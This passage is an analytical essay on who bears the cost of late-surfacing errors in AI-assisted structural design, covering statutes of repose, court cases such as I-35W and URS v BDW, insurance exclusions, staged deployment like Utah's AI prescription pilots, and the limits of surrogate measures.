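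American bridges are easier to trace. Every state must keep a file on each bridge, and each bridge has a number in a national inventory. After the I-35W collapse, Minnesota was able to identify its bridges of similar design. The inventory does not record which software was used to design a bridge, but one more field would be enough to add the AI model's version. A comparable index for buildings would need little more than an identifier, a date and the name of the model, and everything else could stay in the building's own file.

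## The view that designers should stay liable for late failures

If a firm discovers in 2040 that an AI model gave 120 of its buildings the wrong supports, somebody has to pay for the repairs. Supporters of long liability think the designer should pay, mainly because a firm that expects to pay for a failure in thirty years has a reason to prevent it now. The firm can decide for itself whether that takes a second calculation, a stronger beam or doing the job without AI, and regulators don't need to be able to judge the design.

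*Errors in Structural Engineering*, a 1988 review in the *Journal of Structural Engineering*, argues similarly that engineers in general take a strong interest in preventing errors if whoever makes an error bears its full cost. If the whole profession shares the cost, that interest weakens, and engineers look instead for a failure rate that society will tolerate.

The argument works only if the designer is still liable when the error surfaces.

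### The I-35W bridge in court

Minnesota had a statute of repose, which ends a designer's liability a fixed number of years after the work, even if no one has found the fault. (A statute of limitations usually starts to run only when someone is hurt or discovers the defect.) In *In re: Individual 35W Bridge Litigation* (2011), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied a 15-year period to the I-35W bridge, which opened in 1967. Ordinary claims over its design had therefore expired in 1982, 25 years before it collapsed.

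By then the design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, had become part of Jacobs Engineering through a series of mergers. Jacobs's lawyer, James O'Connor, said in MPR News' *Design firm says it should be free of 35W bridge claim* (2011), "My client never touched the bridge." The state had paid about $37 million to 179 survivors and relatives and wanted Jacobs to reimburse it. Sverdrup had promised in its 1962 contract to cover such claims, but the court held that the promise had expired too.

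The state's case survived only because the legislature had passed a special law in 2008 that let the state recover the payments from anyone who had contributed to the collapse, whatever other laws said. The court ruled that the law revived the expired claim without violating Jacobs's constitutional rights, and Jacobs later settled for $8.9 million, according to CBS News' *Minnesota settles last 35W bridge collapse case*.

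The state had hired URS, an engineering firm, in 2003 to inspect the bridge. URS settled for $52.4 million without admitting fault, and its insurers covered the bill, according to MPR News' *Engineering firm to pay $52.4M in bridge collapse* (2010). URS tried to recover some of its losses from Jacobs, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held in a companion case that the claim had expired. URS and its insurers therefore paid almost six times as much as Jacobs, the successor to the firm that had designed the gusset plates.

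None of this could have made anyone at Sverdrup more careful in 1965, because nobody there could have foreseen a law passed in 2008. The delay also damaged the evidence. O'Connor later described a drawing that no one could authenticate or remember, and old letters suggesting that the state had insisted on the alloy steel. He was defending Jacobs, but any court would have trouble establishing who made a mistake forty years earlier.

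### When the clock starts and stops

According to the National Law Review, 48 US states have a statute of repose. In most states the period runs from the completion of the work, and in some from the design or construction work at issue. The American Institute of Architects' *Statutes of Repose* (2025) lists periods from 4 years in Arkansas and Tennessee to 12 in Pennsylvania, with 10 the most common. New York and Vermont have none.

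The institute defends these limits on the grounds that architects lose control of a building once it is finished, and could otherwise face claims over decades of bad maintenance. This concern is reasonable. At Surfside, for example, the design was badly wrong, but the owners also added heavy paving fifteen years later.

French law holds builders, including architects and engineers hired by the owner, liable for ten years after the owner accepts the work. Bloch, a former Paris lawyer, traces the rule to the Civil Code of 1804. If the damage is serious enough, the owner does not have to prove fault, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Ten-Year Rule*.

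Britain's longest liability period applies only to homes. The Defective Premises Act 1972 requires developers and engineers to build dwellings properly. Claims under the Act once had to begin within six years of completion, as the law firm Cripps explains in *Building Safety Act 2022*. Section 135 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* (2022) extended the limit to 15 years for new homes and, retrospectively, to 30 years for homes completed before 28 June 2022.

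The table compares these periods with an error whose risk is spread evenly over 50 years.

| Rule | Clock usually starts | Period | Share of the risk covered | Would it reach a 40-year-old error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states with a statute of repose | Completion | 4 to 12 years | 8% to 24% | No |
| New York and Vermont | No repose period | No fixed end | Up to 100% | Possibly |
| France | Owner's acceptance | 10 years | 20% | No |
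| British homes completed before 28 June 2022 | Completion | 30 years | 60% | No |
| British homes completed later | Completion | 15 years | 30% | No |

Britain's 30-year liability period also doesn't cover AI errors in new homes, because it applies only to homes completed before ChatGPT existed. Liability under the 1972 Act for a block of flats finished in 2027 will end in 2042.

Minnesota extended liability after a disaster, and Britain did the same after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. Designers may expect legislatures to do so again, which could make them more careful even where the current liability period is short. But insurers can hardly price a law that doesn't exist yet. The law firm Collyer Bristow also questions whether the 30-year period is fair to both claimants and defendants. The Act requires courts to dismiss a revived claim if allowing it would breach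 the defendant's human rights.

### Paying for errors before anything collapses

Liability would have little effect if it began only when a structure collapsed. In the earlier column example, about 98 of every 100 flawed columns were still standing after 50 years.

English law can make designers pay much earlier. In late 2019 the developer BDW, whose brands include Barratt Homes, discovered defects in URS Corporation Ltd's structural designs for two groups of high-rise blocks. BDW repaired the blocks although it no longer owned them, no resident had made a claim, and any such claim would have been out of time. It sued URS for the cost.

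The court rejected URS's argument that BDW could recover nothing because it had paid voluntarily, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025). It also held that the 30-year period covers a developer's claim against its engineer where that claim depends on the 1972 Act, and that the developer can seek a contribution from the engineer before any resident has sued. The judges decided points of law on assumed facts, so whether these repairs were reasonable remained a question for trial.

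The ruling makes inspection after construction more useful, because a developer that finds an old design error can repair it and claim the cost from the designer. If the court had sided with URS, a developer in BDW's position would have had a financial reason not to look for errors.

### Claims over transfer slabs

Transfer slabs will be a large test of these rules. Most were built in the past 25 years or so, which puts those in homes within the 30-year period. Kenny, Masser and Modell (2026), in *Punching shear*, contrast them with RAAC, a lightweight concrete used mainly between the 1950s and the mid-1980s. When problems with RAAC came to light, many buildings that contained it were already too old for claims.

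Kenny and his fellow construction lawyers expect claims against the contractors and structural engineers who designed the slabs. Surveyors who missed visible cracks before a purchase could also face claims, as could managing agents who never commissioned a survey. Residents of Stratford Halo Village in London, who had to leave at short notice in 2025, have sued the building's owner.

The law firm Kennedys sets out the likely defences in *Defective transfer slabs in buildings*. A designer can argue that the slab met the standards of its time, or that it was sound when finished and deteriorated later. Even if the design broke the rules, the designer may have used reasonable skill and care, because the methods were common and the profession had no agreed alternative until November 2024. Kennedys did not expect a flood of claims like the one after Grenfell, though it apparently wrote this before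 the evacuation of Royal Gateway this autumn.

The common-practice defence is a serious problem for this view because it is strongest when the error is most widespread, such as when every firm trusts the same AI model. France's rule largely avoids this problem because the owner doesn't have to prove fault.

A widespread error is also a problem for insurers, who rely on most of their customers not making claims at the same time. Araullo (2026), in *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026*, reports a survey of 15 American insurers of architects and engineers. They named structural engineering most often as a discipline with severe claims. About 80 per cent could offer more than $5 million of cover, and 40 per cent up to $10 million. Large firms can combine several policies, but a small practice with $5 million of cover and few assets cannot pay for a collapsed tower. Once a potential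 loss exceeds the practice's cover and assets, any increase in that loss gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

### When an AI model did part of the design

A firm that has to pay for an error by the AI model in its design software may want to pass the loss on to the company that sold the software, which may want to pass it on to the model's developer.

Software licences commonly disclaim responsibility for results and limit the supplier's liability, often to the fees the customer has paid. If a firm pays £20,000 a year for a design tool and an error in the tool leads to £10 million of repairs, a licence that limits liability to one year's fees would let the firm recover only 0.2 per cent of its loss. The model's developer would bear almost none of the cost, even though it is the one party that could correct the error for every user at once.

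Insurers are also trying to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. An LLM that writes a structural calculation would fall within it. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) tells policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption of the exclusions, because the industry relies heavily on Verisk's forms.

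But Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability policies, and engineers usually insure their design errors under a separate professional policy, also called errors and omissions cover. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion that matters more to engineers, because Berkley wrote it for errors and omissions cover, among other lines. It excludes claims arising from the use or development of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). As of July 2026, it was unclear how many insurers would adopt any of these exclusions, and some may charge more for AI risks instead.

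According to NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), most underwriters insuring engineers were not yet using AI as a criterion in 2025, but they had begun to ask firms how they supervised and reviewed AI-assisted work. Software companies may have more trouble getting cover. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are narrowing AI cover in technology errors and omissions policies, which these companies buy.

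The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make it easier for injured people to claim from software companies. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A supplier cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. If a claimant shows that a defect is likely, but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect unless the supplier proves otherwise. An engineer's failure to notice the defect does not reduce the supplier's liability to the injured person.

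The directive still leaves out much of the loss from a bad design. It compensates people, not companies, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes, such as an office block. A supplier can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It is unclear whether a court would call a model defective if its supplier had told users to check every answer.

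The time limit is a bigger obstacle. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, which for an AI model probably means its release. If a developer releases a model in January 2027 and a building designed with it opens in 2031, claims against the developer would end in January 2037, when the building is about six years old. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but it is uncertain whether an ordinary model update would count. The directive allows 25 years where a personal injury is slow to appear, which fits a disease that develops over decades much better than an injury in a sudden collapse.

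### What a distant loss is worth today

Even a designer who is certain to be liable in thirty years has less reason to worry about it than the size of the loss suggests. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a loss of £10 million in 30 years is equivalent today to

£10 million / 1.05³⁰ ≈ £2.3 million

A firm that expects to earn 10 per cent on its money would put the figure at about £570,000.

Those figures assume that the loss is certain, but most flawed buildings never collapse. If a building has the error from the column example and a failure risk of about 3.2 in 10,000 a year, and a collapse would cost the designer £10 million, the expected cost is £3,200 a year. Discounted at 5 per cent, that comes to about £25,000 over ten years of liability and £49,000 over thirty, so tripling the period only doubles the designer's incentive.

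The designer also doesn't know which designs contain the error. If 1 in 100 does, a firm liable for thirty years has reason to spend about £490 per design on preventing it, which is probably less than a second full calculation would cost. A £500 million collapse would justify spending about £24,600 per design, but few firms could pay such a claim.

Making designers pay for repairs gives them a stronger incentive to be careful than lengthening the liability period does. If engineers find one in five of these errors during the thirty years, and each repair costs £2 million, then on the same assumptions repairs add about £2,000 per design, roughly four times what the risk of a £10 million collapse adds. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that *URS v BDW* could do more to make designers careful than another decade or two of liability for collapses.

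The designer may also no longer exist. If 3 per cent of firms closed each year, about 40 per cent would be left after 30 years. Jacobs inherited Sverdrup's liability through a merger, but a small practice may simply close. According to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2023), Britain's Building Safety Act lets some claimants pierce the corporate veil and pursue companies connected with the one that did the work. That doesn't help if the practice had no connected companies.

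Insurance has a similar gap. Engineers' professional policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the design is much older. STRUCTURE magazine's *Survey findings offer insight to potentially mitigate claim risk. Part 3* explains that a firm has to report a claim in the year someone first makes it. If a building designed in 2027 fails in 2045, the firm therefore relies on its 2045 policy. If the insurer added an AI exclusion in 2035, the firm could lose cover for work it did while fully insured.

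### Cover that outlasts the firm

France has dealt with much of this by making insurance compulsory. Builders must prove they are insured before work starts. The law treats every such policy as lasting for the full ten years of liability, whatever the contract says (French Business Law, *Article L241-1 of the French Insurance Code*), so the cover doesn't depend on annual renewal.

The owner has a separate policy that pays for repairs before anyone establishes who is liable, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Construction insurance*. The trade magazine Building says the procedure aims to pay the owner within 105 days, and the insurer can then recover the money from the responsible contractor or its insurer. Compulsory insurance covers only building works, although the ten-year liability applies more widely.

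A government could require the same cover for 30 years. An insurer would then have to price a policy in 2027 to cover failures as late as 2057, including those caused by AI models that had been in use for only a few years. Many insurers would probably refuse or charge a great deal. NSPE found that American insurers already prefer to cover an engineer's risks under the firm's general professional policy instead of insuring individual projects.

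A reserve fund could pay for late failures when the designer and the insurers are no longer around. In the earlier example, where 1 design in 100 had a serious error, the overall chance of collapse was 23 in 100,000 over 50 years. If each collapse caused a £10 million loss, the average loss would be £2,300 per building, which the fund could collect when the building is finished. The EU directive allows similar schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, preferably without public money.

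The fund would cope much less well with the same error in many buildings. Repairing the 120 buildings with the wrong supports at £1 million each would use up the payments from about 52,000 buildings. If careful and careless firms pay the same amount, the fund also spreads the cost of errors across the profession, which the 1988 review said would weaken engineers' interest in preventing them.

Insurers can restore some of that interest by checking designs. Those that sell ten-year cover often require independent technical inspections before they accept a building. The insurance and inspections together can cost up to about 1.5 per cent of the structure's value, or £150,000 for a structure worth £10 million. Part of that is the premium, but even a small share of the total would pay for far more checking than the £490 that liability for a collapse would justify. An insurer can also refuse a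 poor design or charge more for it. Because it sees claims from many firms, it may notice a faulty AI model before any one of them does. However, an insurer whose cover ends after ten years has no financial reason to look for an error that is likely to surface in year 40.

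## The view that AI's use should widen only as its record grows

Supporters of staged use want to limit how many buildings an AI tool's error can reach before anyone discovers it, whereas long liability periods and insurance settle who pays afterward. Engineers would first use the tool on familiar structures whose failure would hurt few people, such as farm sheds and low retaining walls. They would move to harder work only once the tool had done well on these.

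Starting there makes engineers more likely to notice an odd answer, because they know roughly what size the parts of a familiar structure should be. It also limits the harm if they miss one, since any collapse would be of an empty shed rather than a block of flats.

ICE's *Could AI design a bridge* similarly suggests that design offices automate tedious, low-value tasks first, partly so that they can learn to use AI where little is at risk. It expects them to move on to more complex tasks as confidence and capability grow. National Highways gives similar advice on untried temporary works.

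Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Position*, arguing that safety research has to come before anyone deploys AI agents that keep producing new kinds of output. One reason they give is that outputs judged safe at one stage may not represent the more novel ones that come later. Structural design tools mostly do fixed tasks, so they don't fit the paper's definition of such agents well. But the same problem arises whenever a regulator widens a tool's use, because a good record of designing sheds is weak evidence that the tool can design towers safely.

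"Familiar" also has to mean more than "common". Gusset plates and transfer slabs were both common when engineers got them wrong. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that an AI tool trained on old designs with a high carbon footprint is unlikely to produce low-carbon ones. A tool could pick up unsafe habits from old designs in the same way.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Medicine already has a working example of staged use. In October 2026, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the oversight loosens:

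| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and covers only the services in the approved proposal. Any change to the proposal needs a signed amendment, and the company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm.

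An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has a similar structure. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

This approach suits acne because the results come quickly. A physician can disagree with a prescription the same day, and the patient usually knows within weeks whether the cream helps or irritates. If none of the first 600 patients has a serious reaction, the state can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 200. That would be a poor standard for most things, but it is acceptable here because a patient can stop using the cream.

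A regulator would learn almost nothing about buildings from the same stages. Suppose 2 per cent of the buildings an AI model designs share an error that makes them fall only under a load that comes once in 500 years. The first 100 buildings would include about two flawed ones. The chance that either falls in the first year is about 0.4 per cent, so a regulator who widened the model's use after a year without a collapse would nearly always widen it despite the error.

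### How long a record takes

Engineers count failure rates in structure-years, where one structure-year is one structure in service for one year. If each structure has a probability p of failing in a year, the chance of seeing no failures in N structure-years is about e^(−pN). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, the record has to be long enough that a rate of p would have produced a failure 95 per cent of the time:

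e^(−pN) = 0.05, so N ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of one in a million a year, slightly stricter than the European one-year target, N is about 3 million structure-years without a failure.

If an AI model designs 1,000 new buildings a year, the buildings will have accumulated 500t² structure-years of service after t years. That total reaches 3 million after about 77 years, when 77,000 buildings are standing. A single failure in that time, even one caused by bad luck, would extend the wait to about 97 years.

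A larger number of buildings shortens the wait. If the model designed 100,000 houses a year, the record would take less than eight years to compile. But this calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every year of a building's life. The houses would be less than four years old on average, so their record would be no evidence about rust that takes decades to do damage.

It also assumes that each structure-year is a separate test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines doubts about that assumption, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A long run of successes may mean that the software has no faults, or that the tests were so alike that passing one guaranteed passing the rest, and more successes of the same kind cannot show which is true. Similarly, a thousand buildings that stand through one mild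 winter in the same city have passed something close to a single test.

Aircraft regulators face a version of this problem and have a partial answer. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights but have only about 1,000 test flights before it is certified. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that, at the start, regulators need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of flights, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Bishop and colleagues later worked this idea out mathematically for self-driving cars, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

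This is the best formal argument for widening by stages, but it applies poorly to buildings. It assumes engineers already have some confidence that the software has no faults, based on how they wrote and verified it. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in an LLM. The argument also requires each stage to be a real test. Every flight uses the aircraft's controls from take-off to landing, but in most years a building comes nowhere near its design load.

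A few structures can reach their design load soon after they are built. An owner can fill a water tank to its design load in the first week, and formwork, the temporary mould that holds wet concrete, carries its heaviest load within days. An AI model could quickly build up a useful record on these structures, but that record would cover only strength under one well-known load. It would be little help in judging how the model handles wind on a tower.

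### What gets built before the first warning

Proving that a tool is safe takes decades, but a regulator might accept a lower standard and let use widen until something goes wrong, then stop. How well that works depends on how many flawed buildings exist when the first one fails.

In the example above, the model designs 1,000 buildings a year and 20 of them are flawed. After t years, the flawed buildings have been in service for a combined 10t² structure-years. Each has a 1 in 500 chance of meeting the critical load in any year, so

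expected failures = 10t² / 500 = 0.02t²

The chance that nothing has failed after t years is e^(−0.02t²), which drops to one half at 5.9 years. By then about 5,900 buildings are standing, of which 118 contain the error. There is a 10 per cent chance that the first failure takes longer than 10.7 years, in which case at least 210 buildings contain the error. If investigators then take two years to find the cause while the model stays in use, engineers add another 40 buildings with the error.

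Less severe errors stay hidden for longer, so they spread to more buildings. In the table, only the yearly chance that a flawed building fails changes from row to row. The middle row uses the earlier example of a structural column that had lost a quarter of its capacity.

| Yearly chance that a flawed building fails | Median time to first failure | Buildings standing | Flawed buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
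| 1 in 500 | 5.9 years | 5,900 | 118 |
| About 1 in 3,100 | 14.7 years | 14,700 | 294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26.3 years | 26,300 | 526 |

These figures are optimistic in assuming that the critical load reaches each building independently, as the weight of a crowd might. If all the buildings stand in one city and the critical load is a storm, the median wait for the storm is almost 350 years, and when it comes the flawed buildings fail together. A regulator could reduce that risk by limiting how many buildings a model designs in the same region.

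The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise that a design error caused the first failure and connect that error to the model. If they blame the contractor or the storm, the count keeps rising until the next failure.

### What learning theory says about delay

Computer scientists have studied the general problem of learning from results that arrive late. They measure a learner by its regret, which is the reward that the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. As a learner improves, its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

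Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay adds to regret. Their motivating example was web advertising, where a system has to choose more adverts before it knows whether anyone clicked on the last one. Let R(n) be the limit on regret after n decisions when results arrive at once, and let G be the expected maximum number of results outstanding at any one time. With delay, the limits become:

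- R(n) plus a term proportional to G, if each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution (the "stochastic" case).
- (G + 1) × R(n / (G + 1)), if outcomes can follow any pattern at all (the "adversarial" case, which does not require an actual adversary).

In the stochastic case, the delay is roughly a one-time setback. The learner makes decisions without feedback until results start to arrive, and after that it learns as fast as it would with no delay.

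The adversarial case is worse because the method handles delay by running several copies of the learner, and a copy that is waiting for a result cannot make another decision. Suppose a regulator makes one decision a year about an AI model and learns the result 30 years later. The method then needs 31 copies, each of which decides once every 31 years and so makes only three or four decisions in a century. In many of these problems R(n) grows with the square root of n, so the delay multiplies the limit by √31, or about 5.6.

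Structural design is somewhere between the two cases. If the same tool kept designing the same kinds of building under the same loads, society would bear the risk of roughly one generation of buildings designed before anyone knew how well the tool's designs held up, and then benefit from what it learned. But tools, codes and traffic all change, so a result that arrives in 2057 may be of little use to anyone choosing a tool that year.

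Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a limit that applies more directly to oversight. They describe a rule that makes an AI agent more cautious after each harmful outcome and relaxes a little after each harmless one. If every outcome becomes known within D rounds, then after t rounds

average loss ≤ target + (C + D + 1) / (t + 1)

where C depends on how cautious the rule is at the start. The part due to delay is D / (t + 1). With one round a year and a delay of 30 years, it takes about 3,000 years to fall below 0.01. Counting each building as a round makes no difference. At 1,000 buildings a year the delay is 30,000 rounds, and the term needs 3 million rounds, which again take 3,000 years. And 0.01 is an excess of one harmful outcome in every hundred decisions, when the aim for buildings is closer to one in a million.

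This is an upper bound on the loss, not a forecast, so a real regulator might do far better. Under the formula, a regulator can also cancel the delay term by starting with enough caution. But the rule relaxes so slowly that a regulator following it with a target of one in a hundred would choose only the safe fallback for about 3,100 years.

Even these discouraging results rest on assumptions that don't hold in structural engineering. Joulani and colleagues assume that every outcome eventually becomes known, and their adversarial limit requires that the delay does not depend on the decision. In buildings it does, because a badly undersized beam fails sooner than a slightly undersized one. Overman and Bayati assume that every loss is discovered within a fixed time and that a fallback exists which never causes any loss. The obvious fallback is conventional human design, which has also led to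 collapses. Overman and Bayati also consider their method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

The least realistic assumption is that feedback arrives at all. Nearly all the flawed columns in the earlier example last more than 50 years, and owners will eventually demolish many of them without learning of the flaw.

Delay remains a problem even when a learner concentrates on the worst outcomes. *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that try to reduce the average loss in the worst share of cases, which is closer to what a building regulator cares about. The paper's guarantees improve as the delay shrinks, but they also assume a fixed maximum delay. The theory therefore gives regulators a strong reason to look for measurements that arrive sooner than collapses do.

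### The model is replaced before its record matures

Critics of staged use point out that nobody will be using the same AI model in 77 years. Researchers testing LLMs on structural problems used GPT-5.2 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in October. If a firm uses one version on 1,000 buildings for a year and then retires it, those buildings add 1,000 structure-years to the version's record each year. At that rate, the record would take 3,000 years to reach 3 million structure-years.

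A record can therefore mature only if some of it carries over from each version to the next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much can carry over for self-driving cars. The goal is 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more than about one death per 92 million miles. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no road testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of road testing.

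Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) assume more doubt in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter trials without a failure then replace only about 120 summer trials. Each further winter trial adds less, because the assessor's doubt about the comparison limits what winter trials can add in total. The car itself stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave software changes for later work.

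It is hard to see how anyone could be 99 per cent certain that a new LLM is no worse at structural design than the last one. A new version can be better on average and still make a rare mistake that the old one did not. Data from a failure doesn't help much either. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the data obsolete.

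Supporters of widening AI's use in stages can reply that the record should be kept for the firm's whole procedure, not for the model. If a firm keeps the same checks, the same limits on what it lets AI design and the same senior engineers, much of what keeps its buildings safe stays in place when the model changes. This is reasonable for errors that the checks catch, but the errors they miss still depend on the model.

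One benefit of rapid replacement is that it limits how many buildings a single version's error can affect. On the figures above, a version that designs 1,000 buildings and then retires can put its error into only about 20 of them. But if the next version learned from the same data, or the firm gives it the same faulty instructions, it may repeat the error and add to the number of flawed buildings.

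### Waiting also costs lives

The other main objection is that people make design errors too. If AI makes fewer, every year of waiting produces more flawed buildings than necessary.

If people make a serious error in 1 design in 100, as in the earlier illustration, about 12 of the 77,000 buildings built during the 77-year wait would collapse within 50 years of opening. If an AI model would have halved the number of errors, about six of those collapses would result from insisting on a full record first, any of which could be as deadly as Surfside.

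Nobody knows whether any AI model would halve the errors, and the same lack of feedback makes it hard to find out. But the objection does show that delay can't be assumed safe. It also exposes a double standard, since nobody asked for a record of 3 million structure-years before engineers could use finite element software or build transfer slabs. Supporters of staging could answer that the experience with transfer slabs suggests some record should have been required.

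A sensible compromise is to widen AI's use in stages, based on what happens when the AI is wrong. Firms could use AI widely now to recheck old buildings, as long as owners don't cancel human inspections because of it. If the AI misses a fault in a building that nobody was going to recheck, the building is no more dangerous than before, and a false alarm takes up an engineer's time. The design of new blocks of flats should come last, since an error there creates a new danger.

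### What a limit on numbers achieves

Expanding AI's use in stages cannot prove that it is safe within a useful time, but it can limit the damage from an undiscovered error. The next table returns to the error that a 1-in-500-year load reveals, with different limits on how many buildings the model may design each year.

| Buildings a year | Median time to first failure | Buildings standing | Flawed buildings |
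|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 years | 5,900 | 118 |
| 100 | 18.6 years | 1,860 | 37 |
| 10 | 58.9 years | 590 | 12 |

Cutting the rate tenfold reduces the number of flawed buildings at the first failure only about threefold, because that failure also takes about three times as long to occur. A limit on the total has a more predictable effect. If a regulator stops a model at 500 buildings, about 10 will be flawed however long the error stays hidden. At £1 million each, repairing them would cost £10 million, compared with £118 million for the 118 in the top row. Limiting use to buildings with few occupants would also reduce the number of people at risk.

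The regulator then has to decide when to raise the limit, and waiting to see whether a building collapses is a poor way to decide. With 10 flawed buildings, the median wait for the first failure is about 35 years. A five-year pause would end without a failure about 90 per cent of the time, even though the buildings were flawed.

The pause is more useful if engineers spend it recalculating the designs. If 2 per cent are flawed, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one flawed design. A few firms could recalculate 150 buildings within a year or two, instead of 77 years. The recalculation would reveal the error only if the people or software doing it did not make the same mistake.

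## Whether quick measurements can stand in for results decades away

A regulator who recalculates 150 designs instead of waiting 77 years for collapses is relying on a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. Engineers who verify a design before construction also rely on a surrogate, because they treat passing the code check as a sign that the building will stand. Critics object that engineers correct the errors these measurements catch, so the errors left in finished buildings are the ones the measurements miss.

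Medical researchers faced this problem first. In a trial of an AIDS drug, they can measure the virus in a patient's blood long before they can count deaths. Statisticians have worked out what has to be true before the virus measurement can replace the death count.

### What a surrogate has to satisfy

The classic condition comes from a 1989 paper by the statistician Ross Prentice. Once you know the surrogate, knowing who got the treatment must tell you nothing more about the late outcome. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, write it as

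A ⊥ Y | S, X

where A is the treatment, Y the late outcome, S the surrogate and X whatever was known beforehand. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In probabilities, P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X).

Suppose the treatment is "designed by AI", S is the result of the code check, X is the type of building and its site, and Y is whether the building fails within 50 years. The condition then requires that AI and human designs that pass the check be equally likely to fail within 50 years when the building type and site are the same.

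If that holds, nobody has to wait for Y. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a method called the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome among past cases with the same early measurements:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

An analyst would first calculate the failure rate of old buildings for each combination of building type and check result. AI models and people would then design new buildings, and the analyst would use the rate for old buildings with the same type and check result as each design's expected failure rate. The estimated effect of AI is the average expected rate for the AI designs minus the average for the human designs.

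Hung and Chen list three assumptions behind this method, and each could go wrong for buildings:

- Nothing that affects the outcome differs between the two groups, apart from X and the treatment. If firms give AI the easy jobs, it will look safer than it is.
- The surrogate satisfies Prentice's condition.
- The link between early measurement and late outcome is the same in the old cases as in the new ones. The old buildings had human designers, older codes and lighter traffic.

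### More passes and more hidden errors

Suppose that 99 per cent of AI designs and 97 per cent of human designs pass a code check. Suppose also that every design that fails has a serious error, and that 2 per cent of the passing AI designs and 0.5 per cent of the passing human designs contain a serious error that the check missed.

| Per 1,000 designs | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the check | 10 | 30 |
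| Pass with a hidden error | 20 | 5 |
| Pass and are sound | 970 | 965 |

The AI model makes fewer serious errors in total than human designers, 30 against 35. But engineers correct the designs that fail the checks, so contractors build about 20 flawed designs from the AI and 5 from humans. An index fitted to the human record would give every passing design a 0.5 per cent chance of a hidden error, so it would predict only 5 flawed designs from the AI.

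Correcting that prediction by counting collapses would take a very long time. If each hidden error removes a quarter of the capacity, as in the earlier column example, the expected number of collapses in 50 years would be about 0.3 among the 20 flawed AI-designed buildings and about 0.08 among the 5 flawed human-designed ones, so most likely neither group would have any.

If 3 per cent of passing AI designs had hidden errors, AI would lead to more flawed buildings (40 against 35), even if contractors built every design as first drawn. Yet AI designs would still pass more often, and passing designs would still be much safer than failing ones, whoever drew them. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate measure that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse.

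Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give an example from video streaming. A change to the service might make loyal subscribers watch much more, while people who were already likely to cancel watch slightly less. Total viewing would rise, but more people would cancel. An AI tool could similarly raise the overall pass rate while making dangerous mistakes more likely, if it got more ordinary beams through the check, where mistakes were seldom dangerous, but did slightly worse on transfer slabs.

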